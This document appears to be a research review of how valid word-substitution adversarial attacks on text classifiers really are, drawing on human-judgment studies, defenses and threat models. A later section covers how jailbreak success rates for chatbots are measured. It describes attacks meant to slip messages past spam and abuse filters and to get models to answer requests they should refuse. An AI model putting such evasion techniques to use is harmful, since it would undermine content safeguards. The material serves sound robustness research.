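Most attack papers have used fewer than ten human judges, or none. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge over 3,000 texts. They ran nine word-level attacks from TextAttack against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant labeled five altered and five original reviews and said whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. Later, participants compared other altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

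| Attack | Original label kept (%) | Flagged as altered (%) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| Fast genetic attack | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
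| All altered texts | 71.86 | 60.33 | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.78 | 21.43 | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks didn't cause all of that disagreement. If readers make ordinary mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of text, and an attack reverses the correct label for a share *c* of them, then

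0.7186 = 0.8878(1 − *c*) + 0.1122*c*,

which gives *c* = 22%. If the damaged texts instead became impossible to judge and readers guessed, the share would be 44%. For TextFooler, the same two calculations give only 4% and 7%, and for BAE they give 43% and 86%.

Each attack received about 210 label judgments, so its percentage has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. The differences among the four attacks above 80% could be chance, but their lead over BAE and CLARE is too large to be. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take replacements from a language model's predictions, so the new words fit the sentence but may differ in meaning from the originals. TextFooler and the fast genetic attack choose replacements using word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together.

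The attacks rank differently on label preservation than on suspicion scores. BAE's texts were among the worst at keeping their labels, but readers flagged them less often than those of any other attack except the fast genetic one, because a fluent sentence doesn't look altered even when its meaning has been reversed.

The number of changed words affected how suspicious readers were of a text but showed no correlation with whether they gave it its original label. Capping the share of changed words, as TextDefender does at 10% and 30%, may therefore make altered texts less conspicuous without making their labels more reliable.

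The 60% detection rate comes from participants who were informed in the questionnaire about computer-altered text, and half of the reviews they first judged were altered. If only 1% of a website's comments were altered and its moderators did as well as the participants, about 97% of the comments they flagged would be genuine.

One of the study's findings looks like the result of a coding error. Dyrmishi and colleagues report, with surprise, that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and the paper seems to count "yes" as reporting an error. The attacks with the most reported errors in this part of the study had the fewest when readers compared texts side by side, which makes sense if the answers were reversed. If so, readers flagged 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they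 considered grammatical.

### From word pairs to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They calculated this from ratings of individual word changes, and nobody rated the complete texts.

Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT on news items and short Yelp reviews, and collected 100 word changes from each of four attacks. Ten crowdworkers saw each change in a short fragment of text, with the new word highlighted, and rated their agreement that it preserved the fragment's meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Workers also rated 100 word pairs per attack without context. The researchers counted a change as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

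| Attack | Average rating in context | Changes rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

To get from changes to texts, they required every change in a text to be valid. If *q* is the share of valid changes and *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, the estimated share of valid texts is

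*p*(1)*q* + *p*(2)*q*² + *p*(3)*q*³ + …

With *q* = 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one word is changed, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. After nine changes, which is typical for TextFooler on news items, the chance is about three in a million. Nearly all of the estimated 4% therefore comes from texts with one or two changes.

The formula assumes that valid changes are spread evenly across texts, but some texts probably offer better synonyms than others. Suppose every text has two changes, each with a 48% chance of being valid in half the texts and no chance in the rest. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of the texts would be valid, twice the formula's estimate.

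Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes aren't independent but argue that their estimate is still generous. One of their reasons is that readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each is acceptable alone. They didn't test this. The sample was also small. With 24 valid changes out of 100, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and the formula magnifies the error for texts with several changes.

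Judges in a 2024 contest for attacks on misinformation detectors did rate whole texts, and their results were nearly as low. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that they found 11% of one team's altered texts kept their meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports 7% for another team, with 63% changed in meaning and 30% nonsensical. The teams used different attacks on different data, so the results support only the general conclusion that few altered texts keep their full meaning.

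That is a stricter test than whether readers still give a text its original label. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues did so for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts. The studies used different data and attacked different models, but most of the gap between 4% and 86% probably comes from their different definitions of a valid text.

### A defense that undoes finished attacks

Hauser and colleagues also argue that a simple defense can stop most of these attacks. During training, they replace important words with random neighbors among the synonym-adjusted vectors. When the classifier receives a text, a post-processing step makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the eligible words in each, and adds up the classifier's scores. Training alone lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news items and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. With post-processing, the rates fell to 3.9%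 and 4.4%, and accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than a percentage point.

However, Hauser and colleagues did not test the attack against the complete defense. They ran TextFooler against the classifier without post-processing, then applied post-processing to the finished texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and keep changing words until its final answer changed. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and leave that test for later.

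SAFER is a close comparison because it also combines the results for copies of a text with random synonyms. Li and colleagues used TextFooler to attack the whole system, with averaged scores and a shared synonym list, and SAFER kept 46.6% accuracy on news items. The figures from Hauser and colleagues imply about 90%. Much of that difference may come from the order of the steps.

The altered texts are fragile. Hiding a random 5% of the words restored the correct answer for 63% of the successful attacks on news items. The replacement words were also often rare. On news items, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement 18 times. The classifier may have failed partly because it had rarely seen the new words.

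### Why similarity checks accept bad replacements

Hauser and colleagues showed that readers reject most replacements, and Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined why. They first looked at PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of the word applies. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means to speak well of something, but PWWS can replace it with "urge", which WordNet lists as a synonym for a different sense.

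Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news items, only about 20% were synonyms for the right sense of the original word. Another 75% were synonyms for a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word. A program assigned the senses, and WordNet divides them finely, so readers may find some of the 75% acceptable.

The lists that other attacks draw from contain even fewer dictionary synonyms. Among 30 candidates from synonym-adjusted vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. For BERT's predictions of a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. About 27 of the 30 vector neighbors weren't related to the original word in WordNet. Chiang and Lee consider such words mostly invalid but did not have people rate them. Readers accepted about a quarter of the changes that TextFooler made, so they evidently apply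 a looser standard than a match in WordNet.

Attacks use similarity checks to remove bad replacement words. Chiang and Lee measured how well the word-similarity check separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). It scored 0.98 against opposites, because the word vectors were adjusted to push opposites apart. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, so raising the minimum similarity favors changes such as "recommend" to "recommends". A grammar checker doesn't reliably catch these changes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported 0.97 errors.

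The sentence-similarity check failed even when words were replaced with their opposites. This lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms did, and replacing them with random common words usually left the score above 0.80. Two sentences that share most of their words receive similar vectors, whatever the remaining words mean.

This helps explain the results for BAE and BERT-Attack, which check sentence similarity but not word similarity. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate on news items fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%.

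TextFooler already has that word limit, but its sentence check compares each version of the text only with the previous one. Hauser and colleagues changed the check to compare each version with the original, at the same limit. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With limits of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, in the same range as the TFAdjusted results.

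### When people write the attacks

If the programs fail because they don't understand words, people might do better. Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers attack a film-review classifier by replacing words, and required them to preserve meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's response to every attempt, with colors marking the words that most influenced the classifier. Other crowdworkers then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

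The last column below multiplies the success rate by the share of successful texts that kept their original sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |

People did worse than every program at preserving sentiment, even though they were told to preserve it. In a practice round where they could ignore meaning and grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. Among the successful texts that kept their sentiment, the human and machine versions did not differ significantly in how natural they seemed. Mozes and colleagues suggest that swapping single words may be too restrictive even for people, and that changing whole phrases might work better.

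The machine results are much better than Hauser and colleagues' findings would suggest. Length is one likely reason, because a full IMDB review expresses its opinion many times, so a few bad word swaps rarely reverse it. Readers gave BAE's texts the original label 82% of the time here, compared with 55.4% for the short reviews used by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The scoring also helped, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, some of which may have lost their sentiment because of the attack.

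### How much lost meaning matters

For a classifier that only sorts texts into categories, the relevant standard is whether an altered text keeps its label. A news item can lose a company's name or the details of a deal and still be about business. In *TCAB* (2022), five workers labeled each of 5,581 altered texts. The paper describes label preservation as a narrow part of preserving meaning, and notes that tests of full meaning often give much lower rates. The estimate of 96% to 99% therefore doesn't show that most errors under attack are correct labels for the altered texts.

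The result also depends on how researchers ask about meaning, as Morris and colleagues had argued. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then added an explanation and used such pairs to screen out careless workers. An attack may be rated highly because the question was vague, or poorly because the researchers highlighted a single word that matters little to the text as a whole.

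Some attack papers report that their changes barely affect how accurately people label the text. In *SemAttack* (2022), readers labeled 93.9% of altered Yelp reviews correctly, about two percentage points below their score on unaltered ones. But they judged just 50 reviews of each kind, and the test covered only the paper's own attack.

The newest results for word-level attacks again vary with text length. For *LBA*, ten volunteers labeled 50 altered reviews from each of five attacks that use only the predicted label. They agreed with the original label on 62.8% to 70.4% of the short film reviews across the attacks. On the longer IMDB reviews, agreement was 86.9% to 90.6% for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth. *LBA* doesn't report the volunteers' accuracy on unaltered reviews, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary error.

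*LBA* also used GPT-4o as a judge. On short reviews, GPT-4o's judgments matched the original label for 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered texts, compared with 91.5% of the originals. These figures are close to the volunteers', though the attacks had smaller query budgets in this test. The same words can fool both the classifier and a model used as a judge, so people still need to check a sample of the model's judgments.

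Even a small share of valid attacks can matter, because someone who wants to get one message past a filter can generate many versions and pick a good one by hand. Attacks also stop at the first text that flips the label, so if that text is invalid, there may still be a valid one that the attack never tried. Low validity therefore means the published success rate is inflated, but the classifier may still be unsafe.

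### Rewrites that correct the claim

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences, which avoids awkward synonyms but can still change what the text claims. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fact-checking systems by having GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false claims so that a checker would no longer reject them. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. Mistral-7B's version gave the correct year, so the checker was right not to reject it.

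Their method breaks the original claim into simple statements and checks whether the rewrite still makes each one. Its results matched human judgments on 87.5% of 400 pairs. The table compares the ordinary success rate with the rate for rewrites that still made the false claim.

| Rewriting method and checker | Model | All successes | False claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting details, Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
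| Omitting details, Gemma-7B | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| Complex rewriting, BERT | Mistral-7B | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| Complex rewriting, BERT | GPT-4.1 | 57.10% | 51.66% |

The fall to 0.27%, or one claim in 375, is an extreme case because the instructions asked the model to remove or weaken details, and the false detail was often what made the claim wrong. The complex rewrites are a fairer test. GPT-4.1 led Mistral-7B by 37 points when Cen and colleagues counted only valid rewrites, although Mistral-7B had looked stronger before the invalid ones were excluded. An ordinary sentence-similarity filter could not replace this check. For omission attacks on Gemma-7B, the filter cut Mistral-7B's success rate from 78.40% to 32.00%, still far above the 0.27% found when only valid rewrites counted, and lowered GPT-4.1's only from 41.07% to 40.27%.

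### Defenses that ignore real changes

Benchmarks count an unchanged answer as resistance even when the attack has changed the correct label. A defense could therefore improve its score by making the model less sensitive to the words that determine the label.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether training against synonym swaps has this side effect. They trained models on the sentence pairs in MNLI and attacked each model in two ways. The synonym attack succeeds if the model's answer changes when it should stay the same. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same when it should change. Lower is better in every column.

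| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the most protection against synonym attacks but made both models more likely to miss an opposite. The increases of 6 and 11 points are larger than the variation across three training runs. A2T, which trains on the results of an actual attack, gave less protection but caused almost no such increase, so the side effect isn't inevitable. A benchmark that runs only synonym attacks can't detect it.

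Balanced training teaches the model to treat synonyms alike and opposites differently. It reduced both kinds of error, though it protected less well against synonym attacks than SAFER did. Replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the correct answer, so the ideal antonym score isn't zero. Chen and colleagues don't include FreeLB or FreeLB++ in this comparison, so it is unknown whether training on larger embedding shifts makes models ignore opposites.

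Few of TextFooler's successes seem to change the sentiment of a review, so benchmark scores against it are probably the safest guide to how defenses rank on such data. Scores against BERT-Attack are more doubtful because, although TextDefender used a stricter sentence check than usual for this attack, this kind of check accepts replacements that mean the opposite.

Benchmarks could reduce the problem by having people label a sample of the successful attacks. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate that counts only the texts that readers say kept their original meaning. A benchmark for classifiers could instead count the texts that readers say kept their original label. Suppose an attack flips 500 texts against one defense and 400 against another, and readers accept 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. The first defense then has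 300 confirmed errors and the second has 360, so the first now ranks higher.

The sample would need to include texts from attacks on every defense, because an attack may have to change a text more drastically to fool a more resistant model. In the misinformation contest, for example, 96% of the texts that judges rated for the team with the 7% result were meant to fool a model trained to resist attacks. Adding a set of edits that change the true label would show whether a defense had gained its robustness by ignoring such changes.

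## Whether attackers need to hide their changes

Readers in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues flagged about 60% of the altered reviews. That is a weakness in an attack only if the attacker needs the changes to go unnoticed. Word-substitution benchmarks include this requirement by limiting how many words an attack can change and how much the altered text can differ from the original. Critics reply that people trying to get past a spam or abuse filter seldom care whether their messages look altered.

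### The case for hidden changes

The requirement that attackers hide their changes comes from research on images. Early experiments found that pixel changes too small for people to see could make a good image classifier err, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Text researchers adopted the requirement. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), argues that a practical attack must be unnoticeable and keep grammar and meaning intact, because people and grammar checkers easily spot misspellings.

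Automatic scoring is a better reason than realism to limit attackers to small changes. If a change is so slight that nobody would notice it, the original label still applies, so a program can mark the classifier's answer without a human reader. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticize the approach, acknowledge this advantage. A limit on changes also defines exactly which texts the model must withstand, and no defense can be certified without such a set.

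### Who needs an unnoticeable change?

Edits to text are hard to make invisible, because people notice a changed character or word more readily than a changed pixel, as Goyal and colleagues point out. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore separates attacks that try to keep a text's appearance from attacks that try to keep its meaning. Synonym swaps are meant to keep the meaning, but even a small edit can change the correct label. Deleting "not", for example, removes only one word but can reverse a sentence's meaning. The reader studies show how often word swaps also change the meaning.

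Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks or sounds genuine | An advertisement that secretly triggers a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, malware |
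| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports a search for a real product whose attackers had to make undetectable changes, and the search found none. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the cropping. An attacker may prefer subtle changes because they can stay undetected longer and are easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can still try an obvious one.

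A spammer can also write a different message. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. Any defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Whether the defense is still worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share *a* of incoming texts has been attacked, the defense breaks even when

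*a* × (accuracy gained under attack) = (1 − *a*) × (clean accuracy lost).

In TextDefender's results for news items, ASCC raised accuracy under TextFooler by 9.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, so it would improve overall accuracy only if TextFooler had altered at least 19% of all texts. The threshold for RanMASK is 13%. FreeLB++ has no such threshold because it lost no clean accuracy.

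Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of its argument. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and a search such as TextFooler's finds errors reliably. He also defends studying small changes as basic research. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues presented them as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. A forum post, *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, draws a similar distinction and notes that many papers study imperceptible changes without explaining why.

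Gilmer and colleagues argue that defenses against small changes haven't carried over to other kinds of changes. They tested the best defense at the time for images of handwritten digits, which withstood small changes to every pixel, by altering only the background around each digit. The digits remained easy to read, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

### Visible edits on security tasks

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made the same case for text. Most attack papers they surveyed used film reviews, news topics or sentence pairs, which have little to do with security. Their own collection, Advbench, has ten datasets covering unreliable news, fake product reviews, toxic comments, spam and leaks of sensitive information. (AdvBench, a later set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, is unrelated.)

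One paper ranks fooling the filter, keeping the harmful message and making few queries above small changes and good grammar as goals for an attacker. It assumes the attacker sees only whether a message passes the filter, not a confidence score.

To imitate such attackers, they wrote ROCKET, a program that makes crude, visible edits such as misspellings and added text. They compared it with five published attacks, all of which could see only the filter's decisions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT on six of the datasets. For DeepWordBug, which makes typing errors, the table shows the stronger of its two settings.

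| Attack | Fake reviews | Hateful tweets | Toxic comments | Sensitive emails | Spam | Satirical news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.2 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 23.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 94.6 | 56.8 | 40.4 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 30.6 |
| DeepWordBug | 68.8 | 85.4 | 57.6 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| ROCKET | 97.2 | 72.4 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

ROCKET beat TextFooler on all ten datasets. It beat BERT-Attack on five and trailed it on the other five, but BERT-Attack made roughly 6 to 72 times as many queries.

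BERT-Attack also tended to destroy the message. Three annotators per text rated how much of the harmful meaning survived, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). On toxic text, BERT-Attack averaged 0.35, TextFooler 0.87 and ROCKET 1.98. If a score of 1 counts as half a success, BERT-Attack's average success rate on the two toxic datasets falls from 49% to about 9%, while ROCKET's stays at 68%.

The comparison favors ROCKET in one respect. TextFooler and most of the other published attacks were built to use confidence scores, and Chen, Gao and colleagues included no word-substitution attack designed to work without those scores. TextFooler's low rates therefore don't show that BERT resists synonym swaps.

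There is also a good argument that attackers need to hide their changes, because crude edits are easy to block. On the tweets, which average 14 words, ROCKET's edits came to about 1,080 characters per text, compared with 11 for TextFooler. Most of ROCKET's changes were added text, so a simple length check would probably have caught them. An automatic fluency check would have missed them, since a language model rated ROCKET's tweets as more fluent than the originals. This may be because the added text was repetitive and therefore easy to predict.

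Almost no attacks worked on spam. BERT misclassified 0.3% of the unaltered emails in the spam dataset shown, while TextFooler changed its prediction on only 0.1%. The 0.3% includes legitimate emails marked as spam, but a spammer might still do as well by sending a different message as by running TextFooler on the old one.

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* applies a similar approach to misinformation. It covers four tasks, specifies what the attacker knows and wants, and uses a measure of success designed for that purpose.

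### RobTest and its eight kinds of change

Much the same group later built a toolkit, RobTest, for people who want to know where a model is weak. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, drop the requirement that changes be imperceptible and test eight kinds separately:

| Level | Kinds of change | Who would produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings | Ordinary users and attackers |
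| Words | Synonyms, words predicted from context, different word forms | Ordinary users |
| Sentences | Changed syntax | Ordinary users |
| Sentences | Irrelevant added text | Attackers |

RobTest thus treats synonym swaps, the basis of most defense benchmarks, as variation that honest users produce.

Each test has a perturbation degree. This is the number of character edits divided by text length for typos by attackers, the share of words changed for word changes, and one minus the similarity score for sentence changes. At each degree, RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of every text. The average-case score is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly, averaged over texts. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model classifies every version correctly.

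The table gives scores for two sizes of RoBERTa on SST-2 with randomly placed typos. The last column is the share of 50 successful examples that annotators judged to keep both the label and the meaning behind it. All figures are percentages except the degree.

| Degree | Base, average | Base, worst | Large, average | Large, worst | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 92.2 | 42.9 | 96 |
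| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 87.9 | 18.5 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 68.9 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 6 |

At a degree of 0.05, someone who makes a few accidental typos will usually get the right label, but an attacker who can try 100 versions of each text will get past the smaller model on nearly two thirds of texts. The errors are concentrated in certain texts. If every version of every text had the same 9.9% chance of an error, there would be almost no texts for which the model labeled all 100 versions correctly (0.901¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003). The worst-case score also depends on the number of versions, so it can be compared only between tests that use the same number.

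RobTest can also aim its typos at the words that most affect the model's confidence. This lowered the smaller model's average-case score at degree 0.05 from 90.1% to 71.7%, but raised its worst-case score from 35.5% to 66.3%. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the test is incomplete. An attacker who sees the confidence scores can always ignore them, so knowing more can't make the worst case better for the defender. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that the worst-case score rose because aiming at a few words leaves fewer altered versions of the text to find.

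RobTest combines the degrees into a final score by starting at the highest and repeatedly averaging:

*V*ₜ = *βV*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*)*θ*ₜ,

where *θ*ₜ is the score at the next lower degree and *β* is 0.5. The lowest degree therefore gets half the weight and the next a quarter. For typos, the smaller RoBERTa's final scores are 82.7% for the average case and 21.4% for the worst, and the larger one's are 85.4% and 26.4%. The larger model was more robust on all eight kinds of change.

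The weighting reduces the influence of heavily altered texts, which are the least likely to be valid. But validity depends even more on the kind of change. At a degree of 0.05, annotators accepted 96% of the typo examples and 98% of the added-text examples, but only 44% of the synonym examples. Even with a margin of error of about 14 points, many of the errors counted against a model in the synonym test are not real errors. Giving the mildest changes the most weight doesn't fix this. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest using the human ratings as weights in future.

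### Do synonym defenses help against other changes?

The security-task study gives the most direct evidence. Its defense, which Mozes and colleagues published in 2021, uses word frequencies to detect replaced words and restore common ones. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks for which the defense restored the correct answer.

| Attack | Product reviews | Hateful tweets | Sensitive emails |
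|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 57.9 | 85.0 | 43.4 |
| PWWS | 49.3 | 87.8 | 46.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 18.3 | 17.0 | 25.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ROCKET | 14.2 | 12.8 | 8.1 |

The defense reversed about half or more of the synonym swaps but almost none of the typing errors, probably because a misspelled word has no synonyms to look up. It also did poorly against BERT-Attack, which swaps words for ones suggested by a language model. On a dataset of computer-generated reviews, it restored fewer than 10% of the texts changed by each attack.

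This defense relies on word frequencies, so a training method might generalize better to other kinds of changes. FreeLB++ more than doubled BERT's accuracy on news items under TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps. But FAT gave almost no protection against rephrased sentences, and plain FreeLB didn't help with the distracting text added in AdvGLUE. According to the RobTest paper, most defenses handle only one kind of change, but the paper doesn't run defended models through its own eight tests. Running FreeLB++ and the synonym-based methods through them would show which kinds of changes each one protects against.

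### Success rates for generative models

Most tests of generative models no longer require attackers to hide their changes. The attacker wants the model to answer a request it should refuse, and the altered request can look as strange as the attacker likes. This threat model is more realistic, but the success rates are at least as hard to compare as those for classifiers.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while the second had a single response. If each response has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

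1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each try has only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted unchanged requests to an older open model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. They recommend that any method allowed many tries be required to beat this baseline.

The program that judges the responses is another source of error. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is

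TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system's responses, the measured rate is 46%. With 90% and 30% on the second's, it is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet one system looks much safer.

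*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these effects can be on three small open models. One method had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response answered the request. For one of the models, 31 of 50 responses merely restated the request. In another test, one method led a rival by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five responses per request, which also meant changing how the first method searched.

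*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models as judges against 6,442 human-verified samples. On average, they did only slightly better than chance, and they tended to overstate attackers' success. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) provides a common reference set of 11,100 responses, which people reviewed in two rounds, covering 12 methods and 11 model configurations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting the judge and the stopping rule. It treats rates for different numbers of attempts as different metrics.

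Testing a content filter is simpler in one way, because the filter either blocks a message or lets it through. Someone still has to check that the messages that get through break the rules, and the number of attempts matters just as much.

### Where hidden substitution is still the right test

Hiding the changes matters when the text also has to convince a person. A fake review or false news story works better if it reads naturally, as Chen, Gao and colleagues concede. In such cases, the test should limit changes strictly enough that readers accept the text, as Morris and colleagues did when they used human ratings to set their constraints.

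Synonym swaps are also a good test of consistency when there is no attacker. Two customer complaints that say the same thing in slightly different words should get the same label. The average-case score is more useful here than the worst-case score, because customers don't search for wording that the model mislabels.

Researchers who compare training methods or prove guarantees still need a limited set of changes, and synonym lists provide one. Chen, Gao and colleagues object to the usual assumption that the attacker sees only the model's confidence scores. They argue that a real attacker often sees only the model's decision, while developers testing their own model can see its internals. In the RobTest paper, they partly accept the assumption because using the internals of a very large model can be too slow.

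For a filter against spam or abuse, the main test should allow typos and added text, show the attacker only the filter's decisions, and count an attack as successful only if the changed text still conveys the harmful message. The test can include synonym swaps, but a high score on them alone is weak evidence that the filter can handle deliberate misspellings.
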